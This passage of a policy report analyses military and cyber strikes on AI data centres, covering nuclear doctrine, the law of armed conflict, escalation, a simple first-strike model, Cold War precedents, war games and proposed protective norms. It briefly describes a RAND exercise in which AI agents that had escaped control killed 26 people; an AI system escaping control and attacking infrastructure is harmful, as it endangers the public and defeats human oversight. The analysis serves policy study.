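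Colby's written testimony to the Senate in September is a little clearer, describing the added options as a way of deterring or "responding effectively to a nuclear contingency" (quoted in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, 2026). A drone attack on data centres would not be a nuclear contingency, but a president who has smaller weapons available may find it easier to imagine using one. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that more tactical options would increase the risk of nuclear war. On 24 November Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a classified briefing and for written answers by 15 December (Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*).

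Events in 2026 suggest that the threshold for an American nuclear response is far above the loss of a few commercial sites. Iran's attacks damaged Amazon's civilian infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain, both American partners, and the United States did not respond with nuclear weapons. A data centre that also supports nuclear command is a harder case. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the American nuclear command and communications network includes about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. If any of them relied on a commercial data centre, an attacker who meant only to slow an AI company could also damage nuclear command, possibly including the system that warns the president of a nuclear attack.

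#### The Russian threshold

The doctrine that Putin approved in November 2024 lists several conditions that could lead to nuclear use. One is enemy action against critically important state or military sites, if disabling them would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The Russian word for "action" is broad enough to include a cyberattack. The condition would cover computing that Russia needs to detect an attack or send a launch order, but a data centre that is critical only to banks and ministries could fall outside it.

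This condition already appeared in the 2020 version. The main changes in 2024 concerned conventional war. A conventional attack previously had to threaten the existence of the Russian state, but now it only has to pose a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. The doctrine also mentions reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing the border. It treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both.

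Some of these conditions, read literally, describe what Ukraine has been doing for years. With Western support, it has sent large waves of drones across the border, and in June 2025 it destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. It struck Yandex's data centres in October 2026. Russia has not responded to any of these attacks with a nuclear weapon. Russia uses the doctrine to tell other governments when it might consider using nuclear weapons, but the doctrine does not commit Putin to using them.

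Ukraine's experience suggests that attacks on civilian computing are unlikely to provoke Russian nuclear use. It gives much less reason to expect restraint after an attack on a site connected to nuclear command. An attacker may not know which sites those are, since no government would publish a list.

#### China's promise

China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first would rule out a nuclear reply to a conventional or cyber attack on its AI projects, however important they were. American analysts have long wondered whether China would keep that promise if a conventional attack was destroying its nuclear forces or the systems that control them. An official planning to strike a Chinese data centre should therefore take the promise seriously, but should not rely on it if the site might also serve the Rocket Force.

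### The law on nuclear use

In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found no treaty or customary rule that bans them in all circumstances. But a state that uses them must have a lawful ground for force under the UN Charter and must obey the law of armed conflict. The court concluded that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate that law, but could not decide whether it might be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence "in which the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

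The opinion is not binding, and nuclear states read it as leaving them considerable freedom. A later treaty bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Britain and France hold that the new rules in Additional Protocol I apply only to conventional weapons. Both states remain bound by the older customary duties to distinguish civilian objects from military ones and avoid excessive civilian harm.

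American targeting rules include the same duties. The Pentagon's law of war manual applies that law to nuclear weapons "just as it governs the use of conventional weapons". In 2022 the Department of Defense committed not to intentionally target civilian populations or objects in violation of the law of war. It is therefore unlawful to target a data centre that serves only civilians, whether with a nuclear weapon or a drone.

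Corvia's shared data centre is a military objective, and Arden's planners expected a conventional missile strike on it to kill fourteen civilians and stop the army's image analysis for three days. A nuclear explosion in the same industrial district could kill thousands for much the same military gain, so the harm would clearly be excessive. Arden would also break its duty to choose the less harmful means, because it could use the conventional missile instead.

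An attack on an army-only site in an empty desert would be harder to judge, because it might kill few civilians. Arden would still have to consider fallout and explain why conventional weapons would not be enough.

Suppose instead that the countries are at peace and Arden believes Corvia's next model will end Arden's existence as an independent state. Arden's lawyers might cite the court's words about survival, but the judges left that question open only for a state acting in self-defence. Arden has suffered no armed attack and has no evidence that one is imminent.

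Now suppose Corvia has destroyed all Arden's large data centres with conventional missiles. Arden may defend itself, but it has no lawful need for a nuclear weapon if its aircraft can destroy the missile launchers. A nuclear strike on Corvia's data centres would be even harder to justify, because the missiles did not come from there.

As a matter of policy rather than law, the United States has promised not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none and comply with the NPT. The promise would cover Corvia if it met both conditions, but it does not cover China or Russia. In its 2018 review, the United States reserved the right to adjust the promise as non-nuclear weapons became more dangerous, but the 2022 review restated it without that reservation.

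## How a strike on computing infrastructure could escalate

The attacks on data centres in 2026 did not lead to nuclear use, but they all took place in wars that had already begun. A strike in peacetime could start a war, and a strike in wartime could spread the fighting. Suppose two countries, Arden and Corvia, each have large data centres and missiles that can reach the other's. A conflict between them could grow just because each government acts on what it expects the other to do next, even if neither is reckless.

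### Retaliation and new targets

Suppose Arden destroys Corvia's largest data centre at night, killing four people. To punish the attack and deter another, Corvia destroys an Ardenian data centre of about the same size. That site happens to run hospital systems, and thirty patients die. Arden considers this far worse than its original attack and strikes two more sites. Both governments believe they are only retaliating in proportion, but the conflict escalates because data centres of the same size can differ greatly in their importance to civilians.

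Retaliation of this kind did not end the attacks in 2026. Ukraine struck Yandex about three weeks after Russia stepped up its strikes on Ukrainian data centres, and Russia was still hitting such sites in December. There is no sign that either side turned to a more destructive kind of weapon because of these losses. But the two countries had been bombing each other for years, so any escalation would have been hard to notice.

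*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that a victim may tolerate isolated cyberattacks but decide that repeated ones are unacceptable. So if Corvia ignores four acts of sabotage, Arden cannot conclude that Corvia will ignore a fifth.

The list of targets can grow for practical reasons. Once Corvia loses its main data centre, it moves the work to smaller ones, and Arden adds those to its list. If striking those does not stop the work, Arden adds the power stations that supply the sites, the cables that connect them and the factories that make their chips. Striking the power stations could cut off electricity to whole cities.

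Iran widened its threats from Amazon's sites to other technology companies and undersea cables, but its known attacks on data centres mostly hit Amazon. Ukraine's strikes spread faster, from a search engine to a bank and a social network in about two weeks.

### Attacking to forestall an attack

A government may attack in a crisis because it expects the other side to attack anyway. Strategists say there is crisis stability when neither side would gain enough from striking first to do so. If Arden and Corvia have each lost one data centre, for example, either government may strike again because it expects the other to.

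1. Arden fears another attack and moves its missile launchers out of their bases, where Corvia could easily destroy them.
2. Corvia sees the empty bases on satellite images. Arden would take the same step before an attack, so Corvia readies its own missiles.
3. Arden takes this as proof that it was right to worry.
4. Each government must now decide whether to fire before the other does.

Data centres are vulnerable to a first strike because they cannot be moved or hidden, but losing one does not usually disarm its owner. Corvia could still launch its missiles after losing its data centres, so Arden would gain less by striking the data centres first than by striking the missiles first.

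Preparations for cyberattack are even harder to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that military cyber units need little justification to develop attacks on AI data centres. They offer this in defence of MAIM, because it makes the threat of sabotage more believable. But these preparations also mean that each side may find the other's hackers in its networks during a crisis and have to guess whether they are about to act.

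Poor information about the AI projects themselves adds to the risk of escalation. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the case for MAIM understates how hard it is to see what a rival is doing. If Arden cannot tell whether Corvia is months or years from a dangerous system, it may feel it has to act on the shorter estimate.

Advances in AI could also make leaders more afraid of a first strike on their nuclear forces. Some analysts worry that a superintelligent system could find submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports this debate and adds that even unjustified fears could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

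*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, surveys claims that AI could cause "flash wars", in which machines escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. AI might also help leaders avoid mistakes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that before acting, leaders could ask an AI system how an adversary would respond. That would help only if the system could predict the adversary's response well, and a leader in a hurry might trust it too much.

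### Damage to military command

Arden may hit something much more sensitive than it intended. Suppose it attacks a commercial data centre to interrupt an AI training run, without knowing that Corvia's army uses one hall to process signals from its early-warning radars. Corvia's officers lose some of their radar data just as missiles land on their territory. An enemy planning a nuclear attack might well begin by disabling those radars. Corvia's leader has to decide what is happening with less information than usual, and Arden may not realise that it needs to explain itself.

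The nuclear scholar James Acton calls the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear systems "entanglement". *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, predicts that AI will become ever more integrated with nuclear command and communications. The more those systems rely on large AI models, the more reason armed forces have to use the data centres that run them.

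*Against racing to AGI* also warns that autonomous weapons might disable an enemy's command systems or nuclear weapons so quickly that the enemy could not strike back. Nuclear states would then have to take even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. A sudden failure at a data centre could be one of those signs.

No public evidence suggests that any site hit in 2026 was used for nuclear command. Nuclear states also keep several warning systems, so losing one should not leave a leader unable to detect an attack. This path to war is therefore less likely than retaliation, but its consequences could be far worse.

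### Blaming the wrong state

A cyberattack that makes a training run fail by corrupting its software may leave almost no evidence of who was responsible, whereas a missile's route usually gives some indication of who fired it. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this as an advantage, because some cyberattacks leave few visible signs and can disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout". But the lack of evidence also makes it easier to blame an innocent state.

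Suppose a third country wants both Arden and Corvia to fall behind. It breaks into Corvia's data centre through computers in Arden and ruins a month of training. Arden truthfully denies responsibility, but it would also deny it if it were guilty. Corvia retaliates by disabling an Ardenian site. Arden knows it did nothing, so it sees the retaliation as an unprovoked attack.

Undetected sabotage can also lead to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win, and neither would have much reason to back down.

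Attackers claimed most of the 2026 strikes, so mistaken blame was not a major problem. But reports do not establish whether an American or Israeli missile hit Bank Sepah's data centre. If that can remain unclear for months after a missile attack, governments should expect greater doubt about who was responsible for a cyberattack.

### Racing to finish before the next strike

Arden may hope that destroying one of Corvia's data centres will persuade Corvia to slow its AI project. Corvia could instead conclude that it needs its AI system sooner, because Arden has shown that it is willing to attack. Corvia might then gather its remaining chips under army guard, work in secret and skip safety tests that would take months. Arden would see less of the project and have more reason to fear it, so it might consider striking again.

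Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to explain why two states might get stuck in this position. He begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. In the predicted outcome, each sabotages the other, even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding powerful AGI-based weapons, repeated rounds of play and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes strengthens the incentives to compete. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when he includes dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of an AI system.

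Root's result depends on the payoffs he chose, and real governments have more than two options. Companies also reacted to the 2026 attacks in the opposite way, pausing investment or looking for backup sites abroad. However, none of them was close to having a system that it believed would decide the balance of power, so their caution is weak evidence of how a leading AI state would behave.

### A simple model of striking first

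Arden can compare its expected losses from striking first and from waiting. Let *F* be its loss from a war in which it strikes first, *S* its loss if Corvia strikes first, and *p* the chance that Corvia will strike if Arden waits. (This *p* differs from the one in the earlier deterrence calculation.) This first version assumes that Arden loses nothing if it waits and Corvia does not attack, so the expected loss is *pS* from waiting and *F* from striking first. Striking first therefore gives the smaller expected loss when *p* is greater than *F*/*S*.

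Suppose *S* is 100, in arbitrary units, since only the ratio of *F* to *S* matters. If *F* is 60, Arden gains by striking once it believes an attack is more than 60% likely. Raising *F* to 90 raises that threshold to 90%. A crisis is more stable when *F* is close to *S*, because striking first then saves Arden very little.

Arden's estimate of *p* can also rise during a crisis. Suppose it starts at 30%. Arden puts its missiles on alert, Corvia does the same, and Arden raises its estimate to 65%. If *F* is 60, Arden now has a reason to attack, although neither country planned a war. If *F* is 90, it still has a reason to wait.

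Backups and spare computing lower *S*, because Arden loses less if Corvia strikes first. Corvian missiles that can survive an attack raise *F*, because Corvia can hit back. Both changes raise the threshold. This supports *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which proposes restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats to attack a rival's AI projects.

#### Adding the danger from the rival's AI

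The first version of the model leaves out the reason for most proposed peacetime strikes. Let *r* be the chance that Corvia gains a dangerous AI, *R* the cost to Arden if it does, and *a* the share of that danger that a strike removes. The two choices now cost:

- waiting: *pS* + (1 − *p*)*rR*
- striking: *F* + (1 − *a*)*rR*

Suppose *p* is 0.1, *r* is 0.3, *R* is 200, *F* is 60 and *S* is still 100. The expected loss from waiting is then 64, of which 10 comes from the risk of being attacked and 54 from the risk from Corvia's AI. The table compares this with the expected loss from strikes that remove different shares of the danger.

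| Share of the danger removed (*a*) | Cost of striking | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 64 |

Arden gains by striking only if the strike removes more than about 93% of the danger. If *F* is 90, even a perfect strike leaves Arden worse off than waiting would.

The answer depends heavily on how bad Arden thinks a Corvian AI would be. If *R* is 400 instead of 200, the strike has to remove only about 52% of the danger. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* gives reasons to think *R* is lower than many people fear. China could probably steal an American model, and states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring an attack.

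Covert sabotage looks much more attractive in this model when the chance of war is left out. With a loss of only 5, it is worthwhile even if it removes just 2% of the danger. But if there is a 40% chance that Corvia discovers the operation and goes to war, at a further loss of 60, the expected loss rises to 29, and sabotage must remove about 42% of the danger to be worthwhile. Officials who expect little loss from sabotage may be leaving out the chance of war.

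#### What the model leaves out

In the model, Arden can only attack now or wait. In practice it could also negotiate, strengthen its defences, steal the technology or attack later with better information. The model also assumes that Corvia's AI stops being a danger if Corvia attacks first. If that danger remained, Arden's loss from waiting would be 70 instead of 64, which would make a strike slightly more attractive.

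The model counts only Arden's losses. It leaves out harm to Corvian civilians and other countries, the possibility that Arden's own AI is dangerous, and whether the strike is lawful. It also uses average losses, so a 1% chance of losing 6,000 counts the same as a certain loss of 60. Many people would reasonably reject that equivalence if the larger loss were a nuclear war.

Nobody can measure *r* or *R* with any confidence. A government that already wants to attack can choose values that support an attack, so the calculation is more useful for exposing its assumptions than for approving a strike.

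### How long a strike would delay an AI project

The value of *a* depends largely on how quickly the project could recover. The earlier published estimate of roughly one to five years' delay comes from a quantitative model of American and Chinese progress towards superintelligence. The model starts with the amount of computing a country would need to train such a system, adjusted for improvements in software. It then forecasts how much computing each country will have, subtracts what an attack destroys, and calculates how much later the country reaches the required amount.

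The table shows how the result changes with the type of attack.

| Attack | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of the country's present computing | Little delay, because newly built sites soon make up the loss |
| Destroy the main chip factories | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but the effect fades once most of the necessary chips are already installed |
| Do both | A similar peak delay, and the attack stays useful for longer |
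| Do both, then keep destroying 90% of new computing every month | Much more effective, but the attacks must continue indefinitely |

An attack in the final year of development, when the evidence of danger would be strongest, gained the attacker no more than three years in any scenario.

These figures depend on the assumption that the country under attack would keep building at its planned pace, whatever the cost. Investors and insurers might refuse to fund or insure buildings that an enemy is likely to bomb, which would lengthen the delay unless the government replaced their money. The figures also depend on the assumption that better software follows from more computing. If researchers found improvements faster than expected, the country would need fewer chips and recover sooner.

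A government could also take over the computing that survived. Giving nine-tenths of it to the leading AI company would almost cancel out the effect of the combined attack on data centres and chip factories. A small attack could even backfire. If China blockaded Taiwan, for example, the United States might respond by giving its leading company more computing than it would otherwise have had.

The model covers only lost computing, not the deaths of researchers, long power cuts or the effects of a wider war, all of which could slow a project further. The attacks of 2026 are little help in testing it, because outsiders do not know how many of Yandex's chips survived. The new campus at New Carlisle took about 32 months to reach a gigawatt, which at least makes a delay of years plausible for a large site. The figure of one to five years is best read as a rough guide to the length of the delay.

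Even with these doubts, the estimate makes it hard to defend a value of *a* near 1. A strike that delays the danger by two years removes most of it only if Arden can use that time to reach an agreement, catch up or build a defence, and the strike itself would make an agreement harder to reach.

### Why nobody bombed China's nuclear sites

The United States in 1963–64 and the Soviet Union in 1969 considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Their decisions are a useful test because leaders in both countries had a definite target and feared what a hostile China would do with the technology.

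President Kennedy worried a great deal about China getting a nuclear bomb. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed little interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan, as the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe in their study of declassified records.

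Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. Officials could not be sure they had found every important site, and China could rebuild what it lost. In the model's terms, Johnson thought *R* was lower than others feared and doubted that *a* was high.

On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked, unilateral US attack on China's nuclear sites. They preferred to let China carry out a nuclear test, which it did on 16 October. But they also agreed to look closely at striking the sites if the two countries started fighting for some other reason. War would already have brought much of the harm that a strike risked causing, so bombing the sites would have added less. The same reasoning may help explain why states attacked data centres during the wars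 of 2026 and not before.

The Soviet case came closer to violence. Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969 and clashed again that summer. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, though it had few ways to deliver one. On 18 August a Soviet embassy official in Washington, Boris Davydov, asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The American government did not encourage the idea.

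Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union meant to attack China or only to frighten it. The Soviet and Chinese premiers, Alexei Kosygin and Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks opened on 20 October. The threat probably helped persuade China to negotiate. It also frightened Chinese leaders into leaving the capital and putting their forces on alert that October, when a false alarm could have been disastrous.

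Both cases suggest that leaders hesitate to attack a large rival over a future danger. The leaders hesitated because they doubted the attack would work, feared a long war and lacked the other superpower's support. AI could weaken the first American argument for restraint, that the new weapon would not change much, because leaders might expect a rival's AI to make their nuclear forces useless. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a state may risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

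### What players do in war games

War games let researchers watch people make decisions in crises that have not happened. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes the largest published set of games on an AI race. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a game called *Intelligence Rising*, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams played the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. They invested in research, spied on one another and tried to reach "radically transformative" AI. An outside expert then questioned the three senior facilitators about patterns they had noticed.

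In "quite a few games" the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from succeeding. The attack might be a cyber operation, such as one by China and Tencent against Alphabet. China sometimes turned to physical force, more often when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Teams also tried to negotiate near the end, but usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. Players often broke the hurried agreements they did sign, and some games ended in cyber or military conflict.

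These results support the idea that a state about to lose an AI race may attack, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count the attacks, and the findings rest on what three people remembered. Players also had victory conditions to meet, knew that the game was about to end and did not have to face the consequences of the wars they started. Because attacks often came late, players probably had little time to work out how the victim would respond.

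*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise that tested an American response to an attack by an unknown enemy. RAND ran the exercise four times, beginning in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts. The participants played senior national security officials advising the president after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

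In the first round, nobody knew who was responsible. Players who suspected China saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to respond assertively to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. Players who suspected an AI system that had escaped control wanted to work quickly with China to stop it. The group could not easily do both. Players also leaned towards more aggressive measures because they were unsure whether further attacks would follow.

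The second round, set a week later, revealed that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. A government that had already moved against China would have antagonised a country whose help it now needed. The exercise is strong evidence that informed people can persuade themselves to act against the wrong state when they have to decide quickly, but weaker evidence about escalation, because no team played China and nobody's advice had consequences. Players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that an attacker might have compromised.

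RAND has used this format widely. Girven counts 52 sessions covering nine scenarios, and says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which they describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Such exercises are more useful for identifying what officials do not know than for estimating the chance of war.

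### Would strikes stay limited?

Leaders have good reasons to keep an exchange small. Neither the United States nor China could win a nuclear war in any useful sense, so each would want a way to stop. A rule that only data centres are targets would be easy to understand, and each side could see when the other broke it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises the possibility that a state could show in advance that its retaliation would hit data centres and not cities. Attacks on remote sites may also kill few people, as when Ukraine's drones hit Yandex without injuring anyone.

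*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that, if states communicate clearly and take such precautions, mutual sabotage need not turn into "mutual assured human destruction". The wars of 2026 give this some support, since attacks on data centres continued for months without a nuclear response. But these wars are a poor guide to a strike on China, because neither Iran nor Ukraine has nuclear weapons, and the fighting in both wars was already severe when the attacks on data centres began.

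A closer precedent is from May 2025, when India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days. India first struck sites that it linked to militant groups. By the fourth day it was striking Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries then agreed to a ceasefire. Nuclear-armed states can therefore stop fighting after striking each other's territory, but they can expand their target lists within days.

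The main reason to expect strikes to spread is that a small attack would achieve little. A one-night strike on a single building might stay limited, but the victim could soon resume its work elsewhere. According to the delay estimate, a serious attempt to slow the United States or China would involve several dozen targets. These would probably include chip factories, and many of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan. To cause a delay of more than a few years, the attacker would have to keep bombing new data centres as they opened.

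The victim would also have to judge the attacker's intentions while under attack. Until the missiles landed, it could not be sure that they were aimed only at data centres, and even then it could not be sure that the attacker would stop after the first wave. If it believed that its AI project was essential to its survival, as many supporters of preventive strikes believe about their own country's project, it would have little reason to accept the loss without retaliating.

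The risk of escalation therefore depends more on the size of the attack and the strength of the country attacked than on the target being a data centre. A few strikes on a weak state would probably stay limited because that state could do little in return. A few strikes on a nuclear power might also stay limited, but they would probably not stop its AI project for long. Stopping it for longer would require missile strikes on dozens of sites over months or years, which that country would almost certainly treat as a war.

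## Proposed norms and agreements on strikes against computing

States could agree on limits before a crisis leaves no time to negotiate. Some proposals would protect civilian computing from attack. A draft treaty would instead permit attacks on forbidden AI projects under agreed conditions. Other measures would give leaders more time or better information before they order a strike.

Each proposal raises the same questions: which states would have to accept it, how others would detect a breach, and what would happen to a state that broke it. The law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on civilian data centres in wartime, so a new commitment is useful only if it improves on that law in one of these respects or extends protection to peacetime.

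### Protecting civilian computing

#### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public. Critical infrastructure means systems the public depends on, such as power grids and hospitals. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, so the UAE could include its cloud data centres.

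The norm has the widest support of any proposal here, but it is one of the weakest. It covers cyber operations but not missiles or drones. Because it applies only to conduct that already breaches international law, it forbids very little that would otherwise be lawful. It would matter most for peacetime sabotage of a data centre that serves banks and clinics. A site used only to train a company's next model provides no service to the public yet, so the norm might not protect it.

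The norm had an early test in December 2015, five months after the experts reported, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack almost five years later, and none has stood trial. A state that breaks the norm can therefore expect a long delay before anyone formally accuses it, and few consequences after that.

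In spring 2026 the council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, condemned attacks on civilian communications infrastructure in Bahrain, Kuwait, the UAE and Jordan. It adopted the resolution by consensus and asked the agency's leaders to monitor and report on such incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE secures UN telecom condemnation of attack on civilian infrastructure* (2026). A rival Iranian draft failed. Regular ITU reports could help establish what was hit and which services failed, which is often disputed. But the resolution carried no penalty, and Iran attacked Amazon's Bahrain data centre again in July.

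UNIDIR wants states and companies to use the Global Mechanism, a new permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, to discuss protecting shared infrastructure. The forum decides by consensus, so any state that has attacked data centres could block a rule against such attacks.

#### A digital emblem

The ICRC is developing a digital version of the red cross and red crescent emblems, a machine-readable marker that a hospital or aid organisation could attach to its servers or internet addresses. An attacker's software could check for the marker before doing damage. In October 2024 governments at the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement's international conference encouraged the ICRC to continue, and internet engineers have begun work on a technical standard. States could start using the marker by agreement among themselves, but would probably need to amend or add to the Geneva Conventions' protocols to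 give it full legal recognition.

The marker would identify only medical and humanitarian systems, which the law already protects. It would create no new protection, and a bank or an AI company could not use it. It could show a malicious attacker where the hospitals are, and an army might put it on military servers, as armies have sometimes misused the painted emblem.

The emblem cannot protect a single marked server from a missile that hits the building, but it could affect the decision to fire. Suppose Arden's hackers find the emblem on a group of servers in Corvia's shared data centre. Arden's commander then knows that a hospital depends on the building and cannot later claim that patients' deaths were unforeseeable.

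#### Separate sites for military work

Most of the 2026 recommendations ask governments to keep military computing away from civilians. In *Bombing Clouds*, a paper from the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, Buzatu (2026) urges armed forces to stop using large commercial clouds by default for sensitive AI work when the same buildings support important civilian services. Where full separation is not feasible, she recommends strictly compartmentalising military data and models.

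When military and civilian computing share a building, software partitions can keep a hacker who attacks the army's files out of a hospital's, but they can't protect the hospital's computers from a missile. Housing the two in separate buildings protects against both threats. A state can do this without any other state's consent, which makes it the easiest proposal to start.

Separating military from civilian computing protects civilians only if the enemy knows about it. Buzatu explains that cloud companies move work between locations and that outsiders cannot see which data a site is processing at a given moment. If Corvia wanted Arden to believe that its largest data centre was purely civilian, it might have to let inspectors in or reveal where the army's servers had gone. Revealing the servers' locations would give Arden a list of lawful targets, so Corvia has a good reason to keep them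 secret, even though its civilians may be harmed as a result.

National data laws are another obstacle. Abuwasel describes how governments require sensitive public data to stay inside the country, and defence contractors, accountants and other suppliers to keep their data there too if they want government work. Cloud companies then serve many kinds of customer from the same few local buildings. Backups in the same country may be destroyed in the same attack, and moving data abroad in an emergency may be illegal. A government could partly fix this by letting hospitals and banks keep emergency copies in another country, as Ukraine did for critical work in 2022.

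Companies could also accept rules of their own. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are preparing voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. UNIDIR also wants governments and cloud companies to agree on who must assess the danger to a site and who must protect it. Buzatu proposes a process like the one that produced the 2008 Montreux Document, in which 17 states restated the law on private military companies and listed good practices. The document created no new legal duties, but it gave governments a common standard to write into contracts.

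A company that broke such a rule could lose its government contracts if auditors found out. It would also have its own reason to comply, because it would probably bear the cost of an attack. Abuwasel cites a 1923 arbitration in which the tribunal awarded a British company nothing for telegraph cables that the US Navy had cut during its 1898 war with Spain. None of these rules would bind the attacker. They would make unlawful or mistaken strikes less likely but give an enemy no new reason to refrain from deliberate ones.

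### A list of sites that neither side will attack

India and Pakistan made a promise of that kind about nuclear facilities in an agreement signed on 31 December 1988. Each agreed not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations, or help anyone else do so. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. The two governments have exchanged the latitude and longitude of their sites every 1 January since 1992.

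The agreement between India and Pakistan has no inspectors and no penalties. When they first exchanged lists of sites, each country reportedly left out an enrichment plant. Yet the exchanges continued through the 1999 Kargil war, and neither country is known to have struck a listed site during the fighting of May 2025, although India bombed Pakistani air bases. No one can prove that the agreement caused this restraint, since both countries also had reason to avoid a radioactive cloud near their own border.

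Some features would transfer easily to data centres. Coordinates can identify a data centre as easily as a reactor, and rivals can already see the largest sites from space, so exchanging lists would reveal little. Two governments could make an agreement without waiting for other countries to join. A government that then bombed a listed site could not claim to have mistaken it for something else.

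The differences are more troublesome:

- A burning data centre does not spread radiation to the attacker's territory. Restraint would have to rest on fear of retaliation or on concern for civilians.
- Most known large AI data centres are in the United States. A rival with only a few would be promising to spare far more than it protected.
- American companies own data centres in countries such as the UAE. A promise between Washington and Tehran would need to cover those sites explicitly, and the host governments would want a say.
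- A data centre can change its work overnight. If listed sites stayed protected whatever they did, an army would have every reason to move its servers into them. If military use ended the protection, each side would need some way to check.

A short list of protected sites would avoid some of these problems. Arden and Corvia might each name ten of their own sites that serve hospitals and payment systems, keep their armed forces out of them and let a neutral inspector visit. Equal numbers would remove the imbalance between a country with many data centres and one with few. The list would leave the biggest training clusters unprotected, so a government worried about its rival's AI could still sign it.

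#### The restraint that Russia and Ukraine lost

Russia and Ukraine may once have had an unwritten version of this promise. A Russian pro-war blogger called "Art Jockey" wrote that both sides had treated attacks on data centres as an informal red line until Moscow crossed it, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). One blogger's claim is weak evidence, and Ukrainian hackers had already wiped a Russian centre's data in 2024. If there was an understanding, it probably covered only missiles and drones.

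Russia also had more to lose. A representative of a Ukrainian internet exchange said that Russia would have to hit a hundred sites continuously to knock Ukraine offline. Serhiy Petrenko, former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business, told The Kyiv Independent that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War concluded that Russia "appears willing to accept this risk". The episode suggests that the risk of retaliation is not enough to prevent wartime strikes on computing.

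A written promise might not have lasted either. In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine accepted a US-brokered 30-day halt to strikes on energy infrastructure, and the Kremlin published a list of the types of facility it covered. Each side soon accused the other of breaking it, and nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The halt lapsed in April. A similar deal on data centres would need at least an agreed start date, a common list of covered facilities and someone to investigate complaints.

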